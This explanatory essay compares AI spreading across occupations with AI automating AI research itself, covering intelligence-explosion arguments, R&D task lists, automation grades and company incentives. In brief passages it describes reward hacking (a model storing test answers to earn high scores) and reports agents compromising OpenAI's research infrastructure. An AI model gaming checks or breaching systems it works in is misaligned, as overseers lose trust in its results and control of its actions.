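# Automating automation: AI that takes over AI research and engineering, compared with AI that spreads across jobs

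## What horizontal and vertical automation mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) can take over human work in two directions. In horizontal automation, AI does tasks in a growing number of occupations and industries. A company might first sell a system that reconciles ledgers for accountants, then adapt it to search case files for paralegals, and later to answer customers in call centres. In vertical automation, AI takes over more stages of a single line of work. Here, that work is AI development, meaning all the research and engineering that goes into making a new AI model. AI first writes the code that researchers used to write, then runs the experiments that use the code, and then chooses which experiments to run.

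Both kinds of automation have begun. On the horizontal side, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used workers' evaluations of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks and found broad, continuous improvement across many tasks rather than sudden jumps in a few. On the vertical side, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reviewed published papers and products in *Automating AI Research* and concluded that the tools needed to automate the engineering parts of AI development already exist. He was less certain about the creative part, but wrote that if current trends continue, models may become inventive enough to replace human researchers in proposing new research directions.

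Most of the literature calls the vertical direction "AI R&D automation" (R&D is research and development). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. The term therefore covers both a programmer using a coding assistant and full automation, in which AI designs, builds and tests its successor without needing a human at any step.

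The words "horizontal" and "vertical" have other uses that can mislead. In business, "vertical AI" usually means a product for one industry, and More Intelligent's *Application Automation*, a newsletter post on workplace software, uses "horizontal and vertical automation" in that commercial sense. A software investor would call a tool built only for paralegals vertical, but in the sense used here it is one more step in horizontal automation. In growth economics, horizontal innovation adds new varieties of goods, and vertical innovation raises the quality of existing ones.

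### How a model is made

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (parameters) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. Making a model takes roughly four steps.

The first is pretraining. A training program feeds the network an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and has it predict each next fragment. After each batch of predictions the program adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the correct fragments would have been more probable. The result is a model with wide knowledge and no particular habit of being useful. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

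The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. This has worked well in mathematics and coding, where feedback is fast and most tasks are verifiable, meaning that a program can score the results automatically and reliably.

In evaluation, developers test the model on standard sets of problems (benchmarks) and look for faults and dangerous abilities. In deployment, the company runs the model for users, often starting with its own staff. Toner and colleagues report that AI companies frequently use new models in their own research before releasing them, so a model may already be helping to develop its successor when the public first sees it.

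All of this uses compute, the computing power that developers need to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Many experiments are small training runs that test whether an idea should be included in the next large one. They use the same chips as training and running models, so a company that gains a thousand automated researchers does not also gain the compute to test their ideas.

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps to reach a goal. A program gives the model the goal, and the model proposes an action, such as a command to run some code. The program executes the command and returns the output, and the model proposes its next action based on that output. This loop lets a model start an experiment, find that it has crashed, repair the code and start it again. At the Georgetown workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate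 about a thousand reinforcement learning environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built alone. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises and is scored.

### Automating automation

When an AI system that does accounting improves, clients get better or cheaper accounts, but the work of paralegals doesn't change. An AI system that does AI research produces another AI model, which may be better at accounting, legal searches, answering customers' questions and AI research itself. Vertical automation "automates automation" in this sense, so progress in one narrow occupation could change how fast AI enters all the others.

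The phrase has also been used more loosely. At a conference in Munich in 2018, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called the period "the era of the automation of automation", Verdict reported. He meant deep learning, in which computers learn from data the rules that programmers once had to write. People still designed the learning systems, and vertical automation means automating that design work.

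Chan and colleagues divide the mechanism into two parts: AI systems add to the research workforce as they become better and faster at research, and this larger workforce then produces better AI systems. Chip design already has a similar kind of feedback, since better computer chips run better chip-design software. But a faster chip helps human designers only with the calculations in their job, and AI may differ in how much of the work it could do. If AI substitutes for people on a growing share of research tasks, each improvement speeds up a growing share of the process. Whether the loop then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and on whether compute and the remaining human steps limit it.

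The idea is much older than the technology. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, set it out in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), which grew out of a lecture at IBM the previous December. In a passage that Stafforini reproduces, Good wrote that a good enough machine could go to work "designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The best-known version came in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument there is short:

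- An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
- Designing machines is one of those activities.
- An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", on the condition that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence when it was easier to make brains the usual way. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* records Good's forecast that such a machine would more probably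 than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong.

Good's argument establishes less than the word "explosion" suggests. If its premises hold, the machine can design a better one, but they don't determine how much better it would be or how long the design would take. Each generation might bring a smaller gain than the last. Good also assumed more than vertical automation requires, because his loop starts with a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. Present systems contribute to AI research while still performing worse than people at parts of it.

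Later writers use the term recursive self-improvement for the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, but they disagree about how much the term should cover. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves a stronger term, autonomous recursive self-improvement, for AI that does much of the work of generating, testing and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction. Under either usage, the loop can run through a whole company of people, agents, tests and data centres, and doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. Under the narrower usage, the improvements from one round must add to the capacity for the next, so a rising AI share of the work is not enough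 to show that the loop is running.

### Tasks and jobs

A task is a piece of work with a definite result, such as reconciling an account or fixing a bug in a program. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. O*NET, the standard American catalogue of jobs, describes about 1,000 of them by their tasks and skills. The research organisation Epoch AI finds its entries far too broad for tracking the automation of AI research.

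Automation applies to tasks. In the economic model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a firm automates a task by switching from labour to machines once machines are productive enough relative to their cost. Jobs change more slowly and less predictably. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that bundle steps into tasks and tasks into jobs, weighing the gains from specialisation against the cost of coordinating more people. In that model, AI only shortens the time the work takes in the short run, while the firm keeps its existing jobs, but in the long run the firm redesigns the jobs.

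The order of the steps also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* shows that when AI can do several consecutive steps, a person can check just the final output. If the same number of steps are scattered through a workflow, each needs its own check, and much of the saving is lost. The same should hold in an AI laboratory, where an agent that writes an experiment's code, runs it and analyses the result can save more human time than three tools that each return their output to a researcher.

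Software engineering shows that automating a task can fall far short of automating a job. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing on their site AI as Normal Technology in June 2026, describe the work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that better models alone will not remove the other two. Even if that forecast is wrong, the amount of code AI writes measures the automation of one task, not how much of the engineer's or researcher's job AI has taken over.

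### An invented example

Suppose an economy has 100 occupations and AI automates 2 of them a year, meaning it does every task in them. These numbers are made up to show the arithmetic. At a steady rate, AI automates 10 occupations in five years. Now suppose AI also begins to automate AI research, and better models raise the yearly rate by half after the first year. The rate goes from 2 to 3 and stays there if this happens once, but keeps climbing if it happens every year.

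| Occupations automated in | Steady rate | Rate rises by half once | Rate rises by half every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Year 3 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Year 4 | 2 | 3 | 6.75 |
| Year 5 | 2 | 3 | 10.1 |
| Five-year total | 10 | 14 | about 26 |

The gap widens quickly after that. Automation reaches all 100 occupations in 50 years at the steady rate, in nearly 34 with the single rise, and in just over eight with the repeated rise.

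The dispute over vertical automation is largely about which of these columns is closest to reality. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak lists four possible results of using AI to automate the creation of AI: a singularity (runaway growth), a steeper trend, a one-time boost, or help in sustaining the existing trend. Progress so far has relied on rapid growth in spending, staff and compute, which cannot continue forever. Automated research might only make up for the resulting slowdown, in which case even the steady column would depend on automation.

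The patterns are hard to tell apart from early evidence. In the table, the single rise and the repeated rise are identical for two years and differ by only one and a half occupations in the third. Toner and colleagues saw a similar problem at their workshop, where some participants expected rapid progress to very advanced systems and others expected an early plateau. Each side relied on its own assumptions about how AI research works, and Toner and colleagues warn that new data on automation may not settle the disagreement.

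How much the yearly rate rises matters as much as whether it keeps rising. If it rose by 2 per cent every year instead of by half, the five-year total would be 10.4, barely more than with no rise at all. Some economic models show similarly slow acceleration. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy that gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but after the first twenty, output per person is only 4 per cent higher than it would have been with constant growth. Their figures are preliminary and cover automation throughout the economy, of which AI research is a small part.

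The example also wrongly assumes that every occupation is equally valuable and that employers adopt AI as soon as it can do the work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work outside research. Law firms would also need time to adopt a model that could do a paralegal's whole job, and faster AI research alone would do little to shorten that delay.

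## The tasks involved in building an AI system

Estimating how much of AI development AI has taken over requires a list of the tasks involved. O*NET, the American job catalogue, is of little use here because its tasks are too broad. Its closest entry to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of the 15 tasks in that entry is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That describes nearly everything such a researcher does. Fixing a bug and planning a year of research would both count, so the entry can't be used to measure AI's progress from one to the other. The catalogue's designers had to cover the whole American economy, and they did so before large language models existed.

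Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a much finer list, with more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled it from earlier studies and their own brainstorming. They split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. They also went into more detail on work that needs research taste, meaning skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it. They considered sorting the tasks by stage of training instead, but writing experiment code would then have appeared under every stage.

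The table gives examples from each phase. The examples for designing, building and analysing come mostly from Toner and colleagues, who compiled descriptions of this work, and from Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), which drew its descriptions from interviews with researchers.

| Phase | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing which experiment to run next; committing a large amount of compute to a project; choosing what goes into the main model |
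| Design | Turning an idea into an experiment plan; designing a benchmark |
| Build | Writing experiment code; creating a dataset; finding and fixing bugs |
| Run | Watching a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong; keeping a large cluster of chips working; keeping the public service stable |
| Analyse | Judging whether results confirm a hypothesis; reading examples of a model's output; working out why a system behaves as it does |
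| Communicate | Writing a memo on the main findings; giving feedback; reporting on progress |

The list is a first attempt, and Epoch AI asks for corrections. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that it includes research decisions but leaves out safety-critical ones, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. That omission matters for anyone worried about control. The list also describes how people do the work now. AI systems might not need to write memos to each other, and they could make progress in ways that look nothing like current research, which the list would miss. Even so, companies have begun to use it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it to classify the work that the company's researchers give to agents.

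### One improvement, followed through

To see how the phases connect, suppose a company's current model makes too many algebra mistakes, and a researcher suspects that the training text is the cause. When a program converts web pages to plain text, it damages the formulas on many of them, so that x² becomes x2. The researcher proposes a data filter, a program that removes the damaged pages before pretraining.

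A research lead has to decide whether to try the filter. Two other projects need the same chips, but she chooses the filter because testing it takes only two small training runs. She gives a research scientist 200 chips for a week to find out whether removing the damaged pages improves the model's mathematics without harming anything else.

The scientist designs the test. He plans to train one small model on filtered text and another on the same amount of unfiltered text, so that a difference in their scores can't come from one being trained on more text. He also defines success in advance as a gain of at least two points on a mathematics benchmark with no loss elsewhere. He writes all this into a specification for a research engineer.

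The engineer builds the filter with a coding agent. Their first version also throws out chemistry pages, because H2O looks like a damaged formula. She notices this when she reads a sample of the deleted pages, and corrects the rule. She then hands over two datasets and the code for the training runs. Agents can already do much of this phase. *ZGCM-1* (Jiyan He, Guang Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small open model was built with agents that wrote filtering scripts, ran them, inspected the resulting mix of text and revised the rules until it met a set of quality requirements.

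An infrastructure engineer runs the training. On the third day a chip fails and one run stops, so he restarts it from the last saved copy. At the end of the week he has two trained models, their logs and their benchmark scores.

The filtered model scores three points higher. But when the scientist analyses the result, he notices that the filter also removed many duplicate pages, which could explain the gain. He revises the design to add a third run that removes only the duplicates. That run gains one point, leaving about two for the filter itself. He sends the research lead a memo recommending the filter, with a warning that nobody has tried it on a large model. She now has to decide whether to use it in the next full training run, a far more expensive decision than her first one.

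So the chain is a loop, and it often contains smaller loops. The researchers Owen interviewed said that a bug or a strange result in the middle of an experiment starts a new round of hypotheses and tests. A mistake in any phase can also spoil the rest. If the engineer hadn't read the deleted pages, the scientist would have tested a filter that removed chemistry, and he might not have noticed from the scores alone.

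The phases that take the most time are not always the ones that matter most. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, although their accounts suggest this work takes little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. In the example, the lead's first decision might take an afternoon and the filter a week to build, but the week is wasted if she has picked a poor question. AI could therefore take over most of the hours in AI development while people still made the choices that success depends on. Counting automated tasks also ignores their importance, because writing a progress report and choosing what goes into the main model each count as one task.

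### Grades of automation

AI can contribute to any phase, in five grades that range from helping people to replacing them. At each successive grade below, the AI takes over decisions that a person made at the previous one.

| Grade | In the data-filter example | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting code | The engineer types, and the AI proposes the next few lines | Accept or reject each suggestion |
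| Completing a specified task | The AI writes and tests a filter that meets the scientist's specification | Choose the approach, write the specification, check the result |
| Pursuing a goal by a method the AI chooses | Told to raise a small model's mathematics score with a week's compute, the AI decides to filter the data and runs the experiments | Set the goal and the limits, judge the outcome |
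| Setting the goal | The AI concludes that the next model most needs better mathematics, and assigns compute to it | Set the company's broad aims, approve or stop large steps |
| Building a successor unaided | The AI does all of this for every part of a new model, then trains and tests the model | Nothing that the work requires |

The boundaries between grades are loose because every specification leaves some choices open. An AI told to write a filter must still work out how to recognise a damaged formula. A grade also describes only one task at a time. An agent that restarts failed training runs overnight without supervision is highly autonomous at that task, but it has not set any research goals.

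The last grade is full automation of AI development, in which no step of the research or engineering needs a human. The definition leaves out raising money, hiring and managing offices, which Toner and colleagues list separately from the core work. A technician could also still replace a failed chip under this definition.

The definition is also about ability, whereas companies and governments may care more about permission. A company could have AI that needs no human at any step and still require a person to approve every large training run. Pistillo and colleagues set a stricter condition for complete "Handoff", which requires agents to have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions, with no human involved. Full automation could therefore arrive well before complete Handoff. The reverse could also happen, in a sense, if a company under competitive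 pressure gave agents authority over decisions they still made badly.

OpenAI and the research organisation Forethought have named three kinds of system on this scale. OpenAI's "research intern" is a system that can carry out a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take a skilled person a few days, while a researcher directs the work. It belongs at the grade of completing a specified task, even though the tasks are long. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building such a system. The intern still needs a lot of supervision. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

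OpenAI aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. This system is harder to classify because the description doesn't specify who would choose the research questions. The description most naturally suggests a system that pursues goals by its own methods and perhaps sets some smaller goals along the way. OpenAI reports that people currently set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. An automated researcher could take over judging which ideas and results to pursue, while people keep the other two roles.

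The third name, "AI systems for AI R&D automation" (ASARA), comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It refers to systems at the full-automation end of the scale, which could do every task in AI R&D and substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. Both ASARA and OpenAI's planned researcher could be called "automated AI research", but OpenAI's system would have human supervisors, which ASARA by definition would not need. Forethought's arguments about what happens after ASARA therefore don't automatically apply once OpenAI meets its target.

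### Why claims of automation conflict

The same company can look almost fully automated or hardly automated at all, depending on how much AI must do before a task counts as automated. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, "collaborates", AI does large pieces of the task under close direction. At 4, "leads", it does most of the task from a broad request, and a person supervises, corrects it and approves the output.

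Pistillo and colleagues bring together figures that Anthropic has published on this scale. By August 2026, more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work was at "collaborates" or above, and 26 per cent was at "leads", up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic found no measured part of the work in which its model, Claude, operated fully autonomously. A newspaper could use these figures to report that Anthropic's research was over 90 per cent automated, about a quarter automated or not automated at all, depending on which level it counted as automation.

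Specialists can also confuse one grade with another. Pistillo and colleagues take the rise to 26 per cent to mean that companies are increasingly handing agents high-level decisions, including safety assessments and deployment decisions, but the figure doesn't support that. At "leads", a person still makes the request and approves the result, and a task can reach that level without involving any high-level decision. Later in the same paper, they report that consequential go/no-go decisions remain under human control. The rise is still striking, but it mostly shows that people at Anthropic were giving Claude broader requests and checking fewer of the steps in between.

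Level 4 means different things on different scales, so a claim that a system has "reached level 4" means little without the name of the scale. On Epoch AI's scale, a supervisor is still in place at level 4. For Jiyan He and colleagues, AI at level 4 plans, carries out and revises the work independently, within objectives that humans define. In *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which covers research automation across the sciences, level 4 is the top of the scale, where AI does research from end to end and the routine work doesn't structurally require people.

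Averages can also make automation look less advanced than it is. Suppose people remain closely involved in most of a company's projects, but AI leads every task in one of them, from choosing data filters to testing the resulting models. The company-wide figures would barely show it, even though that project would already have a nearly closed loop of improvement. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report a level for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. In the data filter example, a company could report that AI leads the building and running of experiments while people still choose which ones to try. This is more informative than a single percentage.

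### What researchers expected in 2024

In August 2024, before agents became part of daily work in the field, Epoch AI published Owen's hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. Four of them had experience developing large language models at leading companies or developing leading open models. All eight said that automation over the following five years would concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and that creating hypotheses and analysing results would come later.

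They disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from descriptions in ordinary language, which could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected a modest effect, and one of them thought a 20 to 50 per cent gain in productivity was an optimistic upper limit.

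Owen's interviewees named five main obstacles:

- **Reliability** (four people). If an agent tests a method from a paper and reports that it failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method was bad or the agent made a mistake. Checking may take as long as doing the work.
- **Open-ended planning** (four). A researcher may have to raise a model's score from 75 to 80 per cent with no instructions on how to do it.
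- **Reasoning over long contexts** (three). A model may accept an entire code repository as input without being able to make good use of it.
- **Deep reasoning** (two). Some design choices have consequences across many connected parts of a system, and the models of 2024 reasoned too shallowly to follow them.
- **Novelty** (two). Frontier work involves methods that nobody has tried, and much of the craft of running large computing clusters never appears in published papers, so models have little to learn it from.

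Some interviewees also had practical doubts that better models might not remove. Three thought agents might use too much compute, which laboratories might prefer to spend on experiments. Two argued that researchers need to know the details of their code to understand its results, so handing the implementation to an agent could make their next hypothesis worse. In the data-filter example, a scientist who had never looked at what the filter removed would have missed the duplicates.

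The two optimists' predictions have come closest to what happened in coding and experiments. For 2029, they predicted something like the research intern that OpenAI says it had by September 2026, although that system still needs frequent steering. The predicted order of automation has also been right, at least in one project whose builders rated it task by task.

Nine core contributors to ZGCM-1 rated how autonomously agents had worked on 11 types of task, and the team then agreed on a level for each. Running and monitoring experiments reached level 4 of 5, as did deployment engineering. Designing the model's architecture and designing its learning algorithms each reached level 2, and no contributor rated either above 3. These are the builders' own judgements about one small model. The agents submitted jobs to their computing cluster, diagnosed failures from the logs and reallocated resources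 without human help, although one of Owen's interviewees had pointed out that research papers seldom describe how to deal with problems in large clusters.

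## Why AI companies automate their own work early

The ZGCM-1 agents needed less help with running experiments than with designing the model, probably in part because a crashed training run is obvious within minutes, while a poor design may take months to notice. Models learn most easily from work that a program can check quickly, and AI companies have a lot of this work. They also employ the people who do it, and they would gain more than most employers from speeding it up.

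### Work that a program can score

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Suppose a company wants to train a model to speed up code. It gives the model a program that takes ten seconds to sort some records and asks for a faster version that does the same thing. A checking program runs each new version against a set of tests. If any test fails, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the old running time divided by the new one.

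| Attempt | Running time | Tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 seconds | All pass | 1.25 |
| B | 4 seconds | All pass | 2.5 |
| C | 1 second | One fails | 0 |

Training makes the model more likely to write code the way it did in attempt B. The company can repeat this with thousands of programs without paying anyone to read the results.

AI companies need this skill themselves. Clark gives the example of kernels, the low-level code that carries out a model's calculations on a chip. Faster kernels let a company train and run more models on the same chips. He adds that kernels are unusually well suited to automation because they are easy to score, so success with them may not carry over to other research tasks.

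The scores are reliable only if the tests are good. If the checking program always uses the same ten sets of records, a model could write a program that stores the ten correct answers and prints them instantly. That program would be useless but earn a very high score. Clark warns that cheating is sometimes the best way to succeed in a training environment, and that such an environment teaches the model to cheat.

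Much office work, such as a memo advising a company on entering the Brazilian market, has no ready-made test of quality. Mercor, which supplies training data and benchmarks to AI developers, built tasks to train agents on professional services such as investment banking (Mercor, 2026). Each task takes place in a simulated company with dozens of documents, spreadsheets and slideshows, as well as chat and email servers. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning for office work too, but someone has to build the simulated office first, whereas a software project often comes with its own tests. That gives AI engineering a head start, which may shrink as more companies build simulated offices.

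How far the head start extends into research depends on how much of research is engineering. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that much of it is, because researchers spend so much of their time writing code, running experiments and looking for small efficiency gains. But he thinks models often fail completely at proposing interesting hypotheses.

### The company as its own customer

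A model can also learn by imitating people. When a training run crashes, an engineer might open the log, see that the chips ran out of memory, reduce the amount of data in each batch and restart the run. If the company records what she saw and typed, it can train a model to predict her next action from what was on her screen. Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, points out in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that AI companies can collect such recordings from their own researchers. He lists suitable tasks, such as turning instructions into code, checking for bugs and watching experiments for signs of trouble. He thinks companies that want faster research are probably training models on these tasks already, but gives no direct evidence. An AI company that wanted to train a model on paralegals' work in the same way would first need a law firm to hand over confidential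 files.

An AI company also knows which parts of its own work cause delays, whereas if it sold to hospitals, it would have to discover their delays from outside. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into technical trouble. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI's staff say coding agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

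When a new model is ready, the company can give it to its own researchers without negotiating a contract or waiting for a customer's security review. Most mistakes will only waste some time and compute, but some will be much more serious. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

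The work is also expensive enough to justify heavy spending on AI. Ball says leading AI companies are short of talent and routinely offer their most sought-after staff tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside developers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for each researcher in the top tenth. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but few employers would spend even $150,000 a year on AI for one accountant.

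Finally, the gains from automating its own work also help an AI company with its next product. When AI saves a law firm time, the firm keeps much of the benefit and the AI company receives a fee, whereas an improvement to the AI company's own software can benefit every later model. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, writes that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that runs OpenAI's models for customers, which cut the cost of running them by 20 per cent. OpenAI can use the savings to serve more customers or run more experiments.

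### Gradual for researchers, abrupt for others

Paleka thinks every company that is serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research and development, and works on other jobs only to raise or earn money. So many people are constantly trying to speed up AI research that they find each gain soon after it becomes possible. If a research task still needs a person, that is probably because it is hard to automate.

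A teacher's work may still need a person only because nobody has tried hard to automate it. Models might have the underlying ability to mark essays two years before any company trains them to, and teachers would then see two years of progress in a single release. Paleka expects companies to automate such jobs quickly once they have automated AI research. Automation would therefore feel more sudden to teachers and novelists than to researchers, who would see fairly steady progress.

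The argument depends on companies neglecting other work, and they seem to neglect it less than Paleka assumed. In 2025, he considered coding agents the only competent agents. A year later, Friar presented OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a leading model for professional work and computer use as well as software engineering. Mertens and colleagues also found broad, continuous improvement across thousands of text-based tasks, which suggests that many office workers won't face one sudden jump in AI ability.

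Steady effort doesn't guarantee steady progress either. Researchers could work on one difficult step for years and then suddenly solve it, or automated research could speed itself up. Paleka says he doesn't know whether the automation of AI research will be smooth throughout, and thinks much depends on how far factors outside research hold it back. His forecast is also about what models can do, and schools might be slow to adopt them.

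### Why Paleka measures the company

In *Four views of AI automation*, Paleka considers four things that might speed up when AI automates AI research: the model, the researcher, the company and the whole economy.

A model's skill at research isn't enough to improve the next model, which also depends on compute, data and the people who use the current one. Better tools make a researcher faster, but most of her extra work goes into improving models in general, and only a little improves her own tools. Much of the economy has little to do with AI research, and economic institutions change slowly.

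A company can put its gains back into its own research. Suppose agents let researchers write experiments twice as fast, but the experiments then have to wait for chips. A study of individual researchers might find a large productivity gain even though the company produced new models no faster. But the company can notice the delay and move chips from another project, or train a model to design experiments that need less compute. Paleka also expects models to make more and more of a company's decisions, until measuring the model is the same as measuring the company.

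On this view, tests of models and studies of researchers can both miss the effect of vertical automation on the company as a whole. Paleka knew of no public studies of whole companies. OpenAI has since published figures for its whole research organisation, which by mid-August 2026 used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. That ratio measures how much work agents put in, and OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as such numbers.

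### What companies say they are aiming at

OpenAI has been the most explicit about automating its own research. Chen reports in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) that chief executive Sam Altman said in October 2025 that the company's goals of an automated research intern and then an automated researcher were the "core thrust of our research program". OpenAI gives safety as one reason, since an automated researcher could also work on alignment. It adds that this reason doesn't make rapid recursive self-improvement desirable, and that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely.

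Anthropic describes the same direction in *When AI builds itself*. It is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but says "We are not there yet" about a system that could develop its own successor. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. After a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Google DeepMind is more guarded. Clark quotes only its view that "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible".

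Investors have also funded startups for this purpose. Recursive Superintelligence had raised $500 million by May 2026, according to Clark. Mirendil was founded by two former Anthropic researchers, one of whom had led an effort there to automate AI research and development. It raised $200 million in June (Dina, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*, 2026) and another $1 billion in November.

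The results so far are more modest than these investors' hopes. In October, Mirendil described how one researcher had used agents to train a coding model from scratch. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), the agents ran the experiments while the researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. This arrangement resembles OpenAI's research intern, and neither company has shown a system that can run a research programme without people.

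### The larger market

Paleka treats revenue as a side goal, but it is still a strong motive. Hundreds of millions of people do office work, while Ball says each leading AI company employs a number in the single-digit thousands. If one of these companies had 5,000 staff who each cost it $1 million per year, replacing them all would save $5 billion a year, less than a third of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. Saving wages is therefore a weak reason to automate AI research, and the commercial case depends on getting better models sooner.

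Revenue also pays for the research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for customers, but had only $4.5 billion in revenue. Investors had to cover the difference. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent just over half of that on computing, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

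Anthropic has since become more dependent on its customers, because it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, by Mowshowitz's count. Its customers can leave at any time, while the company has to keep paying for its chips (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A company in that position can't wait until it has automated its own research before improving its products for accountants and lawyers.

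Both incentives favour building better coding agents. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* identifies Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as the biggest driver of its revenue growth. Anthropic would have good reason to build excellent coding agents even if it had no interest in automating research, so its progress in coding doesn't show which incentive is stronger.

### How to tell which incentive is stronger

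Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Research still received far more compute than the year before, because OpenAI's total capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, and half of the new total was about twice the company's entire capacity a year earlier.

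The research half is also hard to interpret, because it includes training models to do office work. A more useful figure would be how much compute a company's own research agents use compared with how much serves customers. This comparison would be most informative during a shortage, when the company can't fully supply both. A shortage may be coming, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If companies raised prices or limited customers' use while giving their own agents more compute, they would be putting research first. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may not control the chips that cloud partners use to serve their models, so they may be unable to move that compute to research.

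OpenAI has published one small piece of evidence of this kind. In August 2026 it restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and in the following week the compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Reinforcement learning on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed compute, so OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips. But a week may be too short to switch chips from research to serving customers, so the episode doesn't show which use OpenAI would have preferred.

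Product releases could provide another test. A company that cared most about its own research might keep its best model in-house for months, using it to develop the next one while selling customers a weaker one. Only a long delay with no other obvious cause would count as evidence, because companies also hold models back for safety testing or for lack of chips. Mirendil's plan suggests a different priority, since it intends to sell automated AI research to anyone who will pay. If its founders thought the technology was worth far more used privately than sold, they would have a strong reason not to sell it.

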